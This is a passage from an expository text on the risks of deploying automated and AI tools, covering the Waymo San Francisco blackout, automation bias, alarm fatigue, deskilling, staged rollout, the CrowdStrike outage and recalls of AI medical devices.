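The hospital tool only needs to read vital signs and send warnings. An installer in a hurry might connect it through a doctor's account, which can also change prescriptions. To find such mistakes, testers should list everything the tool's account can do, rather than what the tool is supposed to do. They should then attempt the forbidden actions on a test copy of the records and confirm that the system refuses them.

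### The San Francisco power cut

A correct output is useless if it comes too late. A car at 40 mph covers about 18 metres a second, so an extra half-second of computing means it travels another nine metres before the brakes come on. Engineers can measure and limit such delays, but setting a limit is much harder when the tool has to wait for a person, as Waymo found in San Francisco.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its driverless taxis were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

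The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then they take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and it stayed where it was until someone replied. At about 5 pm these requests rose far above their usual level and the replies slowed, so cars waited at junctions while traffic built up around them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and told the cars to pull over or return to their depots.

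Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, and in over 96% of them the car drove on by itself. The count includes cars held up in ordinary traffic as well as those stopped at dark signals. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transport authority, SFCTA, both report more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that is nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area, so many of them must have stopped more than once.

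The city gives its own account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which was also written on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments. It lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

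Three incidents directly hindered the fire department:

- At about 2:20 pm the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and firefighters had to move it to make room for the units behind them.
- Dispatchers sent out an ambulance at 5:14 pm, and a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. It arrived 40 minutes late.
- At a fire near Grant Avenue, a Waymo car blocked one of the fire units. A dispatcher who called the company for help was still on hold at 5:53 pm, 21 minutes after the city had first told driverless car companies to avoid the area.

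Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie ended up texting Waymo's co-CEO about the car near Grant Avenue, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

Some of Waymo's figures differ from the city's. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved by hand, while the city documented at least four such incidents. Waymo also says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours, although the car at the substation was in the way by 2:20 pm. SFMTA concedes that its records were never meant to measure the effect of driverless cars, and that this effect is hard to separate from that of the power cut. It also thinks it counted far fewer incidents than occurred,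 because staff had more urgent things to do than fill in reports. The filing doesn't link any injury to the delays.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment and was only now adjusting them to its current fleet size. The checks had worked in smaller outages.

### How the backlog grew

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a large surge in requests can overwhelm remote staff who usually have time to spare. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, and each sends one request every five hours, which makes 200 requests an hour. Ten remote staff who take a minute over each request can clear 600 an hour, so they are idle two-thirds of the time. Then the traffic lights fail, and every car sends a request every ten minutes. Now 6,000 requests arrive each hour, and the backlog grows by 5,400 an hour.

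This pace can't last, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests. If Q cars are waiting, the remaining 1,000 − Q each send six requests an hour, so the backlog changes by

6 × (1,000 − Q) − 600 cars per hour.

The queue stops growing when it reaches 900 cars. By then only 100 cars are moving at any moment, and each request takes an hour and a half to reach the front. Most of the growth happens early, with about 570 cars waiting after ten minutes and about 855 after half an hour.

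With 100 cars and the same ten staff, the same power cut would produce at most 600 requests an hour, which is the most the staff can clear. A company could therefore handle several blackouts with a small fleet, then grow tenfold using the same software and have its cars block roads in the next blackout.

The queue also remains after its cause has ended. If the lights come back while 900 cars are waiting, and each still needs an answer, the staff take almost two hours to catch up. A similar lag may help explain why San Francisco received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service.

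Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). More staff would help only a little. In the example above, each extra person keeps ten more cars moving, so doubling the staff to 20 would still leave 800 cars waiting, and the company would need 100 people to keep up. KQED reports that in March 2026 Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. Staff can also make mistakes, especially when rushed.

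Fewer requests would make a bigger difference. The ten staff in the example can keep up as long as each car sends no more than one request every 100 minutes. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been free to go without the extra check. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, and its director of product management says that cars there no longer need to contact remote staff at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). But this means nobody checks the junctions where the software is unsure. Those are presumably the harder ones, so the 7,000 successful crossings are weaker evidence about them than they seem.

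Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thinks Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. In the calculation, more than half of the invented fleet is stuck within ten minutes, which supports his view. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which should let it react sooner.

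Answering requests in a better order would also help. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspects that companies are poor at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and notes that some of the stalled cars were blocking one another. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, a car blocking a fire engine may wait behind hundreds that are blocking no one. Smith also asks what a car should do while it waits. If the cars had waited at the kerb, a long queue would have annoyed their passengers but not held up an ambulance.

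### Failures across a whole fleet

The power cut led to a common-cause failure, in which one event or fault makes many units or safeguards fail together. Average failure rates don't reveal this risk. If each of 1,000 cars is stalled for 1% of the time, independently of the others, about ten are stalled at any moment and tow trucks can deal with them. If a shared fault stalls all 1,000 together for 1% of the time, the average is still ten, but the whole fleet blocks the streets for a total of three or four days a year. Waymo says that in San Francisco its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers do. That figure may well be right, but it doesn't measure how the fleet will behave when every car meets the same problem at once.

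A safeguard can also fail from the same cause as the problem it is meant to handle. San Francisco's dispatchers needed the hotline because cars were stuck, and according to SFCTA, Waymo blamed the slow answers on the same surge in requests that had left the cars waiting. The power cut also reached Waymo's buildings, so the company began bringing cars back to its depots at about 3 pm. Since July 2026, a California law has required driverless car companies to let first responders reach a human by phone within 30 seconds. To meet that requirement in a blackout, a company needs hotline staff who don't also answer requests from the cars.

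A hospital can look for common causes of failure by listing everything that all its wards depend on. If the deterioration tool sends its warnings over the same wireless network as nurses' phones, a network failure stops the warnings on every ward and also makes it harder to call a doctor.

Another fleet failed on 31 March 2026 in the Chinese city of Wuhan, where robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go began to stop in the road at 8:57 pm, some of them on an expressway. The police blamed a system failure, which was still under investigation when Reuters (2026) reported that at least 100 cars had stopped. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis suffer mass malfunction on Wuhan roads* (2026) reports minor collisions but no injuries. According to AP, one passenger saw a message on the screen that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. A fallback is what takes over when a tool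 fails, and stopping is a common one. It is often sensible for a single faulty car on a quiet street, but it is hazardous when a hundred cars do it at once in fast traffic.

Waymo's fix for dark traffic signals did not cover other problems that can stall several cars at once. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks, and several driverless cars stalled in the crowds. The tow trucks got stuck in the same traffic, so some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. In November, several Waymo cars stalled in heavy rain and the company halted its service for a day. Forecasters predicted more storms for the following week, and Waymo took its cars off the Bay Area's roads at 4 am that Monday, before the worst of the weather, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo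 pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

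## How operators and AI tools fail together

With more remote staff, Waymo would have answered its cars sooner during the power cut, but not necessarily correctly. Companies and hospitals often reassure the public that a human makes the final decision. Strictly, this only establishes who is responsible, but most listeners take it to mean that someone will notice if the tool is wrong. Experiments show that people often miss these errors.

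*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, dealt mainly with industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. She argued that designers automate the parts of a job they understand well, so operators keep whatever was too hard to automate. Operators must also watch the automation and take over when it fails, which tends to happen when the plant is in an unusual state and they have had little recent practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get so little practice during normal operation.

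### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, or to miss what the automation misses. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw a suggested rating beside each image, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures for the most experienced were 82% and 46%.

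These numbers probably don't carry over to a real clinic. The radiologists knew that no patient would suffer from a mistake, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. But a tool that is wrong once in 200 cases gives its users more reason to stop checking.

A missing alert can mislead people as well. Sánchez also describes a study of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, who examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The hospital's deterioration tool misses four patients every ten days. If nurses behaved like these readers, they would find about three of those four without the tool, but only one or two with it.

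Knowing about the problem is not enough to prevent it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points on average. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

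Doctors also defer to other people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. But a faulty tool can mislead more doctors than a mistaken colleague can, because it can give the same bad advice to every ward in the hospital instead of one.

### The school bus in Austin

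A human check can also turn a correct response into a wrong one. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, though it did not crash.

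The car's question was open-ended and gave the agent no wrong answer to accept, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Four other vehicles had passed the bus by the time the agent replied. One guess is that seeing them pass made the road look clear to the agent.

A wrong no could have killed a child, whereas the only harm from a wrong yes would have been an empty car waiting a little longer. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm every no, or keep the car stopped for as long as its own cameras detect a stop arm. A second confirmation would add to the kind of requests that piled up in San Francisco, so the camera rule looks better where the cameras are reliable. The incident came a month after Waymo recalled its software over school buses, and in November the road safety regulator opened a query into 2,895 of its vehicles, according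 to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue means that people respond more slowly, or not at all, after many false or unimportant alarms. It can occur together with automation bias, although the two seem like opposites. The same nurse can ignore the tool's alerts and still take the absence of an alert as proof that a patient is well.

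The hospital's tool raises an average of 6.5 alerts a day, of which 1.6 (25%) are true. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, staff spend about an hour a day checking them, which most hospitals could manage.

Suppose a second hospital buys the same tool, but only 0.5% of its patients deteriorate. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the tool raises slightly fewer alerts there, about 5.4 a day. Only 0.4 a day, or about 7%, are true. The nurses answer 12 false alarms for every real one, and a real one comes every two and a half days on average. A manager who counts only alerts would think the burden was lighter than at the first hospital.

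After a few weeks of needless alerts, a nurse has good reason to finish the current task before checking the next one. Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a US children's hospital for a 2015 study, *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. Nurses who had been exposed to more needless alarms in the previous two hours took longer to respond to the next one. Heavy workload may explain part of this, since a busy shift can bring both more alarms and slower responses.

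The tool's useful sensitivity is its measured sensitivity multiplied by the share of true alerts that staff act on in time. If nurses at the first hospital act on half of the true alerts in time, a measured sensitivity of 80% becomes a useful sensitivity of 40%. A less sensitive tool could then save more patients. If the hospital raises the alert threshold so that sensitivity falls to 70% but specificity rises to 97.5%, the tool raises 3.9 alerts a day, and 36% of them are true. If the nurses trust it more and act on 70% of the true alerts in time, they reach 49% of deteriorating patients in time. These response rates are invented, but a hospital can measure its own by recording how soon after each alert someone reaches the bedside.

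### Loss of skill

People may get worse at a job if a tool does part of it for long enough. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after.

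Before the AI tool was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. In the 734 examinations with AI, the rate was 25.3%. Anyone who looked only at the later period would conclude that the tool had raised detection by about three percentage points, even though the doctors had found adenomas more often before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials of these tools may exaggerate the benefit for this reason.

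The study cannot prove that the doctors lost skill. It compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the extra work alone could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

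Some details of the results are also reasons for caution. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. Part of the fall may therefore be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

Later studies have not reproduced the result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had a detection tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

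| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the tool than before getting it, though some of the inexperienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided detection fell. Any harm may therefore wear off once the tool is gone. That fits Osmani's suggestion about habits, but such a recovery would not help a hospital whose tool fails without warning.

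*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) is closer to the Polish design, because the doctors kept using AI in some rooms but not in others. It covers three years at a single centre, and detection without AI did not decline. However, doctors can improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a small loss of skill. For now, the Polish result is a good reason to measure unaided performance, but weak evidence that colonoscopy tools reduce doctors' skill.

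### Attention while supervising

Even skilled people find it hard to monitor a tool that is nearly always right. Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it.

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB found that the driver had spent much of the trip looking at a phone. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

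The driver was at fault, but so was the way Uber had organised the job. Months earlier, it had cut each test car's crew from two people to one, who had to watch a car that mostly drove correctly. Uber rarely checked the recordings that would have revealed inattentive drivers. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists oversight of the safety driver and the company's safety culture among the issues examined.

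The hospital could create a similar job without meaning to. Over ten days the tool gives no warning for 935 of its 1,000 assessments, and four of those patients deteriorate. A manager worried about the misses might tell a nurse to double-check every patient for whom the tool gave no warning. The nurse would find about one error in every 234 checks, and would probably look less carefully after the first hundred turned up nothing. Ordinary rounds, in which the nurse examines each patient and writes down an opinion before seeing the score, take similar effort but give the nurse more to do than confirm the tool's result.

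### Which remedies work

Asking for the person's own judgement first is one of several techniques, known as cognitive forcing, that interrupt automatic acceptance. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting chatbot users from manipulation, reviews earlier experiments in which forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in tasks with a single decision. But three versions of cognitive forcing failed in a study of 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Users also often find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Staff on a busy ward would soon find a way around such a step, for instance by typing the same first opinion for every patient.

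The order of opinions can affect the AI too. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with a system that compared their opinions with its own. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician went first, against 75% with ordinary resources, so having clinicians answer first brought no visible advantage. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* (The Brighter Side of News) gives a possible reason. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second, but only 3% when it went first, even though the developers had instructed it to reason independently. A hospital that wants two separate opinions should therefore hide the clinician's answer from the model as well as the model's answer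 from the clinician.

*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. Radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. For the hospital tool, a useful explanation could be the last few pulse and blood pressure readings, shown with their times next to the alert, so that a nurse could spot a reading from the wrong patient in seconds.

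In one trial, it also helped to show people how uncertain an output was. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a rating for each case, with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

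Three other language models rated the cases, which may have made the remedy look more effective than it would be in practice. These models can probably spot an error a researcher planted in a recommendation more easily than one they would have made themselves. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

Of the remedies for loss of skill, drills without the tool are the most obvious and have the least evidence. Sánchez recommends regular tests of unaided competence but says the idea still needs a trial. Practice alone may not be enough. In the Polish study, doctors worked without AI in 47% of their examinations after the tool arrived, far more practice than any drill would provide, and their unaided detection still fell. If that fall was real, drills should probably include a score and feedback so that people learn what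 they missed. A hospital could switch off the tool's display on one ward for a day each month, while the tool keeps running and a senior nurse watches its alerts, then compare what the ward's nurses noticed with what the tool flagged.

### When people and tools do better together

Even so, people with good tools often do better than people without them. Sánchez summarises a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, in which radiologists with AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 for the usual pair of radiologists. The share of false alarms was the same, and the reading workload fell by 44%. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at veterans' hospitals, some of which researchers had randomly chosen to receive a detection tool. Adenoma detection rose among doctors of every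 skill level.

Neither study tested the AI alone. That comparison matters little for a colonoscopy tool, which cannot steer the camera, but it matters in diagnosis. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial shows that adding a person to a good tool can lower its accuracy, although GPT-4 is now an old model and the results of Everett and colleagues suggest that a system designed for collaboration can do better.

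*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to gain from working together when the people alone were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better.

An operator and an AI tool together can be more accurate than either alone if each handles the cases it is good at. Leibig and colleagues tested this on past mammograms in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022). Their algorithm decided only the cases it was confident about and left the rest to a radiologist. Alone, it was less accurate than the radiologists, but the combination was more accurate than either. This was a simulation on stored images, so the radiologists had no chance to become bored or trust the algorithm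 too much. A hospital can check for such effects by measuring how many deteriorating patients the tool finds alone, how many the nurses find without it, and how many they find together on an ordinary ward.

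## Why deploy in stages, and what speaks against it

To count the patients that nurses and a tool find together on an ordinary ward, a hospital has to let its nurses rely on the tool before anyone knows how well that works. Starting small is the usual way to limit the risk. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Some failures appear only in live use.
2. Harm grows with exposure.
3. Early use yields evidence about later use.
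4. People can reverse a small deployment.

If all four premises are true, a hospital that starts on one ward will encounter some of the failures that testing missed while they can harm only a few patients. It can then fix or withdraw the tool before other wards depend on it. The premises are true for many tools, but each can be false.

### Where the premises fail

Some failures appear only with real staff or in real traffic, such as alarm fatigue among busy nurses or the queue of cars in San Francisco. But some devices are simple enough to test completely. A safety relay with ten on-off inputs has only 1,024 possible input combinations, and engineers can try them all in an afternoon. A pilot would then take time and teach them almost nothing more about the relay.

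Harm usually grows in proportion to exposure, since a warning tool on ten wards will miss about ten times as many patients as it would on one. But a tool that controls a dam's floodgates can't be deployed on a small scale, because its first wrong output could flood a town. Harm can also grow faster than exposure. In the calculation about remote staff, a blackout stalled most of a large fleet but not of a small one, so the small fleet's good record was poor evidence of how a large one would perform.

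Early evidence also becomes less useful when later patients differ from the earlier ones or the supplier changes the software. Some harms are too rare to show up in a small stage, and others, such as loss of skill, may take longer to develop than the stage lasts.

A deployment is easy to reverse at first. A hospital can hide the tool's warnings on one ward within minutes, although it cannot undo a death. After two years, it may have cut its night staff because the tool was monitoring the patients, and switching the tool off would then be dangerous too.

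### How small the first step should be

Suppose 100 hospitals want the deterioration tool, each would make 100 assessments a day, and a hidden fault produces a dangerously wrong output once in every 500 assessments. Over ten days, one hospital can expect two wrong outputs and has an 86% chance of encountering at least one. If all 100 hospitals start together, they are almost certain to encounter the fault, but they can expect 200 wrong outputs. Starting together therefore raises the chance of detection by 14 percentage points and multiplies the expected harm by 100. But if the fault occurs only once in 50,000 assessments, the single hospital has just a 2% chance of encountering it. These percentages assume that staff recognise the fault when it happens, which is optimistic.

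Economists have studied a similar choice for whole economies. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a new technology that may turn out to be harmful and that some industries could not give up once they had adopted it. In this model, people become more confident as time passes without a disaster, even if few of them use the technology. It is then best to adopt it slowly at first and speed up later. Private firms may move too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

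*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that people discover harm only by using the technology, and that their chance of discovering it is proportional to how widely they use it. In this model, if adoption can be reversed, the best choice is either full use or none. Partial adoption is best only when it cannot be reversed and the risk is moderate. This counts against the usual argument for staged deployment, which treats easy reversal as a reason to start small.

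Gans's result depends on the assumption that 1% of the use yields 1% of the chance of discovery. In the example above, use in one hospital in a hundred gave an 86% chance of finding the common fault, and when learning is that quick, a small start can beat both extremes. For rare faults, the assumption is closer to the truth. Gans doesn't oppose small starts in practice, and his *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) calls for more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

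Even when a pilot would find a serious fault, the delay isn't always justified. Suppose a working tool prevents one death per hospital per month, there is a 10% chance that the tool has a serious hidden fault, and a one-month pilot at one of 100 hospitals would show whether it does. If a faulty tool causes five deaths per hospital per month, launching immediately saves an average of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 lives per hospital, so making the other 99 hospitals wait leads to about 40 more deaths. If a faulty tool causes 20 deaths, launching immediately adds an average of 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 deaths per hospital, so waiting saves about 109 lives. Waiting saves lives on average only if a faulty tool would cause more than nine deaths per hospital per month.

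A tool that only displays a score is unlikely to do that much harm, but one that changes drug infusions by itself might. The case for staging therefore gets stronger as a tool gains authority, and also if harm continues after the tool is withdrawn, for instance because nurses have stopped trusting the ward's alarms. The 10% is the weak point of any such calculation, because nobody knows it before the pilot.

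### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

One of the largest computer failures on record came from an update that a company sent to all its customers at once. The fault was in conventional software, not AI, but the failure is a good test of the premises of staged deployment because the company later published the details.

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, looks for signs of attack on customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released new detection rules for Windows machines "as part of regular operations", according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes such rules as separate from Falcon's AI.

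The rules followed a template that defined 21 inputs, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. The mismatch had caused no trouble since February, because every earlier rule of this type accepted any value in the 21st position, as did the rules in the automated tests. One of the new rules required a particular value there, so Falcon tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed. A separate checking program had approved the rule because it was also written for 21 inputs.

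Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Many belonged to organisations that provide essential services. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which data were available. Of the 1,098 hospital services that went down, 239 dealt directly with patients, including systems for fetal monitoring and for viewing scans. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. The researchers observed the hospitals' systems over the internet, so they could not tell whether any patients were harmed. A few of the outages would probably have happened without the update.

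Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days. It expected to lose $380 million in revenue and spend another $170 million on passengers' expenses and crews, according to Fortune (2024). The Express Tribune's *Delta sues CrowdStrike over July outage that caused major flight disruptions* (2024) reports that more than 1.3 million passengers were affected. Insurance Journal's *Delta Must Face Passenger Lawsuit Over Massive CrowdStrike Computer Outage* (2025) reports that the disruption eased the next day at many other US airlines. Some of Delta's losses must therefore reflect how Delta itself recovered.

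The failed assumption that did the most harm was that a faulty update could be reversed. Technicians could not repair crashed computers over the internet and needed direct access to each machine. CrowdStrike took until 29 July to get about 99% of its Windows sensors back online.

A first stage would have exposed the fault quickly, because an affected computer crashed the next time Windows sent Falcon a certain kind of routine notification. If the company had begun with 1% of the machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. 2LT International News' *Court* (2025) reports that a judge let most of Delta's lawsuit go ahead, and that the airline claims a test on a single computer would have been enough to catch the fault. Delta is probably right, because the fault could be found without live use. A staged release would have given the company a second chance to catch what its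 tests had missed.

Earlier successes had also given CrowdStrike false confidence. It had sent customers several sets of rules of the same type without trouble, but none of them used the 21st input. A good record is evidence only about what a tool has already done, so each update needs its own staged deployment.

CrowdStrike now tests new rules on a small group of machines and then releases them to successively larger groups, which it calls rings. After each step it waits and collects data, and it rolls the rules back if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where they receive updates. The drawback is that machines in the last ring wait longest for rules meant to catch new kinds of attack. But even a short wait between rings would prevent most of the damage from a fault that crashes computers almost immediately.

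### Recalls of AI medical devices

If companies release AI tools too early, recalls should cluster soon after release and among the least-tested tools. Two studies have looked for this pattern in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, usually without a trial on patients.

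*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recall events. Of those events, 79 (43%) came within a year of authorisation, about twice the share an earlier study found for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

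The 43% counts recall events, and one device can have many. It could also overstate the share of early recalls, because recently authorised devices have not had time for late ones. Lee and colleagues therefore also estimated the time to first recall, allowing for the shorter follow-up of newer devices. By that estimate, 3.4% of devices have a first recall within one year and 8.2% within five. About 41% of the five-year total falls in the first year, so the early cluster looks real.

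Early recalls could result from premature release, but also from good monitoring, because users can encounter a fault present at release from the first day. The link between validation and recalls also has other possible explanations. The analysis did not adjust for sales, and users have more chances to find a fault in a device that more hospitals use. Wider use could also help explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Tinglong Dai, the study's senior author, told MedTech Dive that he considers the lack of required clinical studies one of the most important drivers of recalls. The data are compatible with that view but cannot establish it.

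Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been through a recall. The raw rates differ a good deal:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

After adjustment for other characteristics, devices with missing information had a hazard ratio of 1.39, meaning that at any given time they were 1.39 times as likely to face their first recall as comparable devices with a reported study. The 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the result is compatible with a slightly lower risk, no effect, or a risk more than three times as high. The researchers still list missing information among the factors associated with recall because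 they had set a loose standard, an 80% probability that the ratio is above 1.

The study's statistical method is designed to pull weak effects towards zero. That is sensible with 43 recalls and more than 30 variables, but it means the estimate of 1.39 may be too low. The model also adjusts for problems that users and manufacturers reported after release. If untested devices cause more of these problems, and the problems then lead to recalls, the adjustment removes part of the effect the model is meant to measure. The raw threefold difference is no more reliable, because devices that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12%, against 2% for software alone, and the two kinds may also differ in how often they are tested.

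Both studies draw on largely the same FDA list, so their findings aren't independent. Neither recorded how gradually manufacturers introduced their products, so neither tests staged deployment directly. The best support for staging comes from Ren and colleagues. They found that 12 of the 31 devices with reported problems in how people used them had been recalled, compared with 31 of the other 872. Such problems can arise when people use a device in settings it wasn't designed for, and an offline test can't show how people will use a device because it doesn't involve users.

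### The cost of delay

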